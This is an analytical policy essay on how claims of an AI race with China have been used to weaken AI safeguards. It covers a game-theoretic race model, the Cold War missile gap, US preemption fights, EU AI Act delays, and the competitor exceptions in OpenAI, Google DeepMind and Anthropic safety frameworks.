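
Whether to drop a safeguard depends on how bad each outcome would be and on how much dropping it changes the chance of each. Suppose that dropping a safeguard lowers the chance of losing the lead by *q* and raises the chance of a disaster by *p*. If *L* is the harm from losing the lead and *H* is the harm from the disaster, dropping the safeguard makes sense only when *q* × *L* is greater than *p* × *H*. If the two outcomes are equally bad and a three-week test lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, skipping the test makes sense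 only if saving three weeks lowers the chance of losing the lead by more than one point, which seems unlikely when the lead is several months.

The result of this comparison depends on the safeguard. Many people would accept a minor harm to keep a dictatorship from dominating AI, so the race argument is strongest against slow rules that prevent little and weakest against quick tests for catastrophic dangers.

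The argument is stronger if a Chinese victory would itself make a disaster more likely, as the test results for Chinese models suggest. But American developers are safer only because of the safeguards they keep, so if they drop the precautions that Chinese labs neglect, an American victory would not make the world safer.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

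A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by *D*. A lead of 0.2 means that the second team would have to cut its safety by 0.2 more than the leader to draw level. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival has two options:

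- **Take more risk and win.** The rival has to cut its safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so this option is worth *s* − *D*.
- **Hold back.** The leader wins, and its AI works with probability *s*. The rival values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival has no reason to take the extra risk as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the rival would gain by undercutting it. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

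| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Each option is worth 0 to the rival in the first row and 0.2 in the second. Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so the model supports both staying well ahead of China and improving relations with it.

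Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to about 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival takes more risks.

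The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *D* or *e* for real countries. The paper acknowledges several simplifications, including that every team has the same enmity toward every other and that the teams settle on their choices at once rather than over years of responding to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that a disaster in the model harms every team equally. The model also leaves out theft, war and misuse of AI by the winner. It includes no government that can require the same tests of everyone, and no team can share a safety method that doesn't slow its users down.

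Armstrong and colleagues stop at *e* = 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some versions of the race argument come close to that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

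*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be when the winner gains a sizable advantage and everyone suffers from a failure. A plausible reason is that a player who waits gives up the prize and may suffer the catastrophe anyway if someone else causes it. If so, fear alone won't slow a race, and the competitors need an agreement or a common rule.

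### Cheaper ways to stay ahead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a country that races prioritizes both not slowing itself down and slowing its rivals. Restrictions on rivals can lengthen a lead without changing domestic safeguards.

Many advocates of the race favor export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic estimates that closing loopholes in these controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be several times the current gap and far longer than most safety tests take. At an April 2026 hearing, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch compared selling China advanced chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according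 to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict China's remote use of American chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

Export controls also have drawbacks, because they reduce American companies' sales and may push China to build its own chip industry. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls, with limited success. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them. Liang's complaint about the bans is some evidence that they work.

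The Trump administration has nevertheless loosened the controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This fits poorly with the claim that the race leaves no time for safeguards. As with the coal plants, one question to ask is whether a claimant's other conduct matches the claim. Sacks has a consistent answer, because to him winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". But if the goal is to sell the most AI worldwide over many years, a few weeks of testing matter even less, and customers may prefer a tested product.

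A country can also try to reduce the enmity. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Within a week of the agreement, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

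Talks could easily fail, because each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises. But the talks do not require the United States to give up its lead. Amodei wants Washington to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping the export controls in place.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, the United States had a similar argument about a Soviet lead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

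American intelligence agencies summarized their forecasts in secret reports called National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time |
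| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The United States already had dozens of such missiles by late 1961, so the gap was in its own favor. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders made an all-out effort. They did not, partly because their first missile was too cumbersome to be a practical weapon. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, often gave the highest estimates. The argument ended when satellites photographed the suspected sites and did not find the predicted missiles.

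By then the claim had strengthened support for a larger arsenal. The Kennedy administration sped up its missile programs even after learning that the gap did not exist, and the United States eventually deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union then began the large buildup that Americans had feared in 1958.

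In the race model, a leader who overestimates a rival underestimates its own lead. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead but thinks the lead is only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent.

One case does not prove that race claims are usually false. In 1949, American intelligence made the opposite mistake when it judged that the Soviet Union would most likely test an atomic bomb in 1953. The test came in August 1949. Intelligence about AI may also be wrong in either direction because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than missiles. Chips and data centers are easier to count than secret advances in software, and current estimates put the United States far ahead in both.

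### Race talk as a hazard

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that even if no race was under way, talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governments to neglect oversight, and could raise the risk of conflict. They saw some basis for such talk, since China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI and companies were competing for a small number of researchers. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage cooperation.

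*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) went further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks the story could come true, because Chinese leaders who hear that the United States is racing for lasting dominance have a reason to start racing themselves.

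Transformer gives examples of companies that stood to gain from the story of a race with China. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 about the need to beat China to superintelligence. He then started a fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

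These interests are a reason to check a race claim carefully, but they do not make it false. Someone who sincerely expected an AI race might well invest in chips. ÓhÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits the idea of a secret Chinese crash program, for which nobody has produced good evidence, but not the competition between the two countries' companies and armed forces.

A little evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects debates in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but officials in either country could use the other side's words to argue against safety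 rules.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Other writers think that a race is already happening and that it is safest when one careful competitor is far ahead. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment. Anthropic expects that a close race would lead companies to release models without proper tests and make governments afraid to regulate. The formula *s* = *D*/*e* also implies that a larger lead allows the leader to be safer.

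In the model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, since the Trump administration has said much about dominance and little about keeping advanced AI under control. They also question whether China would wait quietly while the United States prepared to overtake it for good. Finally, they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States.

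These objections apply less to a leader who slows down before the most dangerous stage, as Amodei now proposes. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. That is about as long as the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to gain from stricter chip controls. If both estimates are roughly right, the United States could do the extra work and still finish level with China or ahead.

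## How race arguments have been used against AI laws

The Energy Department needed a legal power to overrule Michigan's decision to let the Campbell plant close. Opponents of AI rules have seldom needed such a power, because few binding AI rules exist to suspend. Instead, they have tried to repeal rules, delay rules that had not yet taken effect, stop legislatures from passing new ones, or displace state laws through federal law or action, which lawyers call preemption. Governments have done or tried each of these since 2024, and in each case someone has argued that strict rules would make their side lose its lead in AI.

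Race claims were never the only reason given for opposing AI laws. Companies also complained about compliance costs, lobbied against rules that would bind them, and asked for one national rule instead of fifty. These causes are hard to separate because a company that dislikes a rule for its cost may talk about China when it lobbies. It helps to know when the decision-makers first committed themselves and whether the measure they chose would have made sense without a race.

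### The repeal of Biden's AI order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest new models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. It was the closest the United States had come to a binding federal rule on frontier AI. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 national defense law, so this safeguard itself depended on a security power. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them.

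Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he declared the energy emergency. Three days later, he ordered agencies to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". A president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one, so Trump did not have to declare an emergency or show that Biden's order had slowed anyone down.

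Fear of China was probably not the deciding reason for Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The American panic over DeepSeek, whose R1 model convinced many people that China had nearly caught up, came a week after the repeal. Trump later tied the repeal more closely to the race. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry" just before it says that the country is in a race with its adversaries.

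The repeal still stands. The government can test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when companies agree, but Congress has not restored the duty to report.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California came close to passing a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

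OpenAI had opposed the bill partly by arguing that frontier AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should make the rules. Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when a small model in a hospital or on a power grid might be more dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This was a worry about California's economy rather than the American lead in AI, since a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would take jobs and tax revenue out of the state but remain in the United States.

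Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

| Bill | Main duties on the largest developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
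| RAISE Act (New York) | Largely the same as SB 53 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Largely the same as SB 53, plus independent audits | Passed in 2026; the audits had not begun by July |

New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban and brought the text close to California's. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that lawmakers in other states similarly backed away from broad bills that governors had considered too hard on the industry, and returned with narrower ones.

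Complying with the surviving laws costs little. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply without saying much. His example is xAI, whose published framework describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. Publishing such a framework takes no time away from training a model, so neither compliance costs nor the race with China can justify much opposition to requiring one. Opponents have a better argument that such laws lead to stricter ones, since Illinois added audits within a year of California's law.

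### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Companies that had failed to stop individual state laws could still ask the federal government to block them all. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states and warned that DeepSeek's success showed America's lead was narrow. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years.

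Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had chaired the *Winning the AI Race* hearing that May. The Senate could pass the budget bill with a simple majority only if every clause affected federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws does not, so Cruz made the ban a condition on money from a $42.45 billion federal program that brings broadband to places without it. Bullock (2025), in *The AI moratorium*, examined one of several rewrites, which the sponsors apparently made at the request of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules. A state that wanted to keep its AI laws had to work out whether it could lose broadband money the government had already committed.

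On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, and once the moratorium was certain to lose, Cruz and its other supporters voted against it too. The margin therefore overstates the opposition, but the moratorium still lost in a Republican Senate. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it as an attack on the states, and Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. None of them had to deny that the United States was in a race with China, because they cared more about these other issues.

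Wanting one national rule does not explain the moratorium well either. As Bullock puts it, the clause would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Someone who mainly wanted to spare companies from fifty different sets of rules would have proposed federal rules to replace them.

### From the Action Plan to the December order

Three weeks after the vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds, though it also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Despite its title, the plan supports some safety work, including research on how models work and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

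The Action Plan had no legal force. In the fall, Republican leaders again failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says the order builds on the Action Plan, and Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) places it in a series that began with the repeal of Biden's order.

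The December order makes the plainest race claim of any of these texts. It states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order does not name China, but Trump did when he defended it, according to ABC News.

The order also complains that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes that is hardest on start-ups, that some force developers to build "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate business outside the state. Each of these three complaints applies only to certain laws. A start-up might well struggle with 50 sets of rules on hiring software, for example, but SB 53's main duties don't apply to start-ups. The race is the only one of the order's four reasons that covers every state AI law. It is also the order's reason for urgency. Trump could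 have waited for Congress to write a national standard, but the order calls it "imperative" to act against the most onerous state laws until one exists.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, from Congress, or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. The December order therefore works indirectly:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
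- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on the list lose access to part of their broadband money, as far as the law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.
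- White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress, which may not touch otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

Much of this has gone slowly. The Justice Department pointed S&P Global to a memo of January 9, 2026, that established the task force. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but the department had still not released one when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring. StateScoop's *NTIA delays guidance BEAD nondeployment funds* reports that the government also delayed its guidance on the leftover broadband money.

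In July, the FTC's two members voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling by the end of November.

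### What the threats achieved in Colorado and Louisiana

The December order mentions only one state law, a 2024 Colorado act against algorithmic discrimination. The act covered software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place, so it had little to do with frontier AI. xAI sued over the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24.

The Justice Department (2026) quoted one of its senior lawyers as saying that "success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". A judge has no power to strike down a state law because it might help China, so the department needed a different argument in court. It claimed that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner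 & Block notes that the complaint did not even raise the law's effects on other states.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, so no judge had to decide the case. The new law is based mainly on notifying people when companies use such software. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's lawmakers, but they had been looking for an alternative to the original act for two years, mainly because of its cost to local employers and technology companies. Polis asked them to revise the act on the day he signed it in 2024, and they postponed it in 2025.

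Louisiana gives clearer evidence that the December order worked. longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reports that the state's AI bills stopped after the White House threatened its broadband funding. In May 2026 federal officials had still not said which laws counted as onerous. An undefined threat can be more effective than a published list, because a legislature can't tell which bills are safe and the state has nothing in writing to challenge.

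Most states were not deterred. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to ABC News. Illinois's frontier AI bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said of Trump's threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

### Congress after Mythos

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Preemption had already failed twice in Congress, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months unable to find a Democrat to support it. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the model's hacking abilities had persuaded her to work with Obernolte.

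Their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June. Its main duties for frontier developers include publishing information about their models, reporting serious incidents and submitting to outside verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

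Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a good case for a national rule without relying on rivalry with China. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete to give them the least trouble. Illinois lacks the staff and the legal authority to stop this. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set minimum standards for audits. It would also let the Commerce Department demand better safety frameworks than the one xAI published.

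He nevertheless opposed the draft as written because of its preemption clause, which covers any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, and courts would probably apply it to more than the three state frontier laws that the federal duties would replace. He argued that most AI safety groups would drop their opposition if the clause preempted only those three laws and others like them.

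The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws. In November Trahan proposed to go further with what she calls floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state protections but leave stronger ones in place.

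Congress has not passed any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none reached the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal floor and makes a new moratorium unlikely.

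The campaign for preemption has not yet displaced any state law on frontier AI. It may have done more to keep Congress from acting. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but he opposed it because of its preemption clause.

### Europe's postponement

The largest delay to binding AI rules has been in the EU. The AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone these duties. The Official Journal of the European Union published the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on July 24, and it took effect three days later.

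| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to guess what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means. The Council of the EU cites the delayed standards in the opening recitals of the new law. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the two bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

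Race claims were part of the campaign too. European business leaders argued that the Act's burdens endangered Europe's competitiveness against the United States and China, according to Mondaq's *Recent Amendments to the EU AI Act*. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. Unlike American opponents of regulation, who say it would let China win, these companies also feared losing to the United States.

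Missing standards explain the new dates but not the law's other changes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also lists a narrower definition of "safety component", simpler registration and wider exemptions for smaller companies. These respond to complaints about cost. But the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives the EU's AI Office a stronger role. Raposo, who considers the Act overregulation, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" despite the talk of protecting competitiveness.

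Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the new law does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, and the EU could begin enforcing them in August 2026. If the race had been the main cause of the postponement, the EU would probably have postponed these duties first, because they fall on the companies that are racing. Timing probably helped keep them in place. They had applied since August 2025, so developers had already done much of the work, while the high-risk duties were still a future expense for thousands of ordinary businesses.

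### Whether voters accept the race argument

Few experiments have tested whether talk of a race makes the public want weaker rules. The closest was part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019). Everyone first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read an article urging the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead, another read about the dangers of such a race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read nothing more.

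The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. The control group and the people who had read the call to stay ahead each supported both ideas about equally. Only the people who had read the article on the dangers were significantly more favorable to cooperation than to military investment. This suggests that nationalist appeals are weaker than politicians assume. But the researchers did not ask about regulation, and because even the control group had read about an arms race, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the idea of a race.

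A more recent poll, Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025), measured opinion on the trade-off directly. It found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred faster development with weaker rules. Some people might have answered differently if the question had named China as the country that would benefit. Even so, the gap is so wide that race claims probably get their influence more from officials and donors than from voters, which would also explain why preemption has done better in executive orders than in roll-call votes.

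### Urgency as a reason for stricter rules

The Trump administration changed course after Mythos, although competition with China continued. According to Bullock, the White House set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Officials even discussed requiring developers to get a license first, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine.

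On June 12, 2026, the administration went further and used export control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, it had to withdraw the model from the public. Fable models have since returned to public use.

This emergency action, taken for safety, had some of the same faults as emergency actions taken against safety rules. Bullock writes that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise, that it relied on powers nobody had designed for AI, and that it gave the company no due process. He says that whether the vulnerability behind the decision was serious enough to justify it depends on whom one believes.

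The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with a defined emergency power. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could go to court afterwards. Opponents of the Campbell orders had no such quick hearing. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

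Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. He used the term in its ordinary sense, and using it does not let him suspend any rules. He has to persuade both chambers of Congress, and so far neither has passed the bill.

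Rivalry with China can also be a reason for new restrictions. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models, which are cheap and easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) gives Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The chairs call this use a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models. Their restrictions would apply to Chinese models and leave American developers with more customers.

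## How competition and military demand have changed AI companies' safeguards

Laws such as California's SB 53 hold frontier developers to safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, so much depends on the wording, including any exceptions. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has strong protections in place, but add that it may relax the promise if a rival releases such a model without them. Whether the promise holds would then depend on the least careful company in the industry.

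Section 202(c) is also an exception, but Congress wrote it, and a court decided whether the first Campbell order fell within it. An AI company writes both its promise and the exception to it, and usually decides when the exception applies.

### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made no exception for competitors' releases, but the company added one in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

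Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The condition that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any change is probably the most useful, because outsiders could then object. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak, because almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none. The requirement to judge overall risk could be a serious obstacle to loosening safeguards, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

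OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains its main legal promises and is meant to comply with California and EU law. Under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. That rule has no exception for rivals, though OpenAI still has a good deal of say over what counts as acceptable. The exception is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI continues to call "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

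Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry (Google DeepMind, 2025). It said they would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it lists no conditions and includes no promise to tell anyone.

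Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework are stronger in some respects. Version 3.1, from April 2026, raises the security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to an analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The same analysis finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

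Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then have consulted governments and made its case in public as far as possible.

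The October 2024 version replaced the emergency exception with a broader one for competition. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures that every frontier developer should take at each level of danger, but the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

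- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise lapses once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

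Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent.

Anthropic therefore has to delay only if it knows that its rivals are slow or careful, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it may relax its safeguards. AI companies keep their next models secret, so Anthropic may not know how fast or careful its rivals are, and in that case its policy doesn't require it to delay.

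| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
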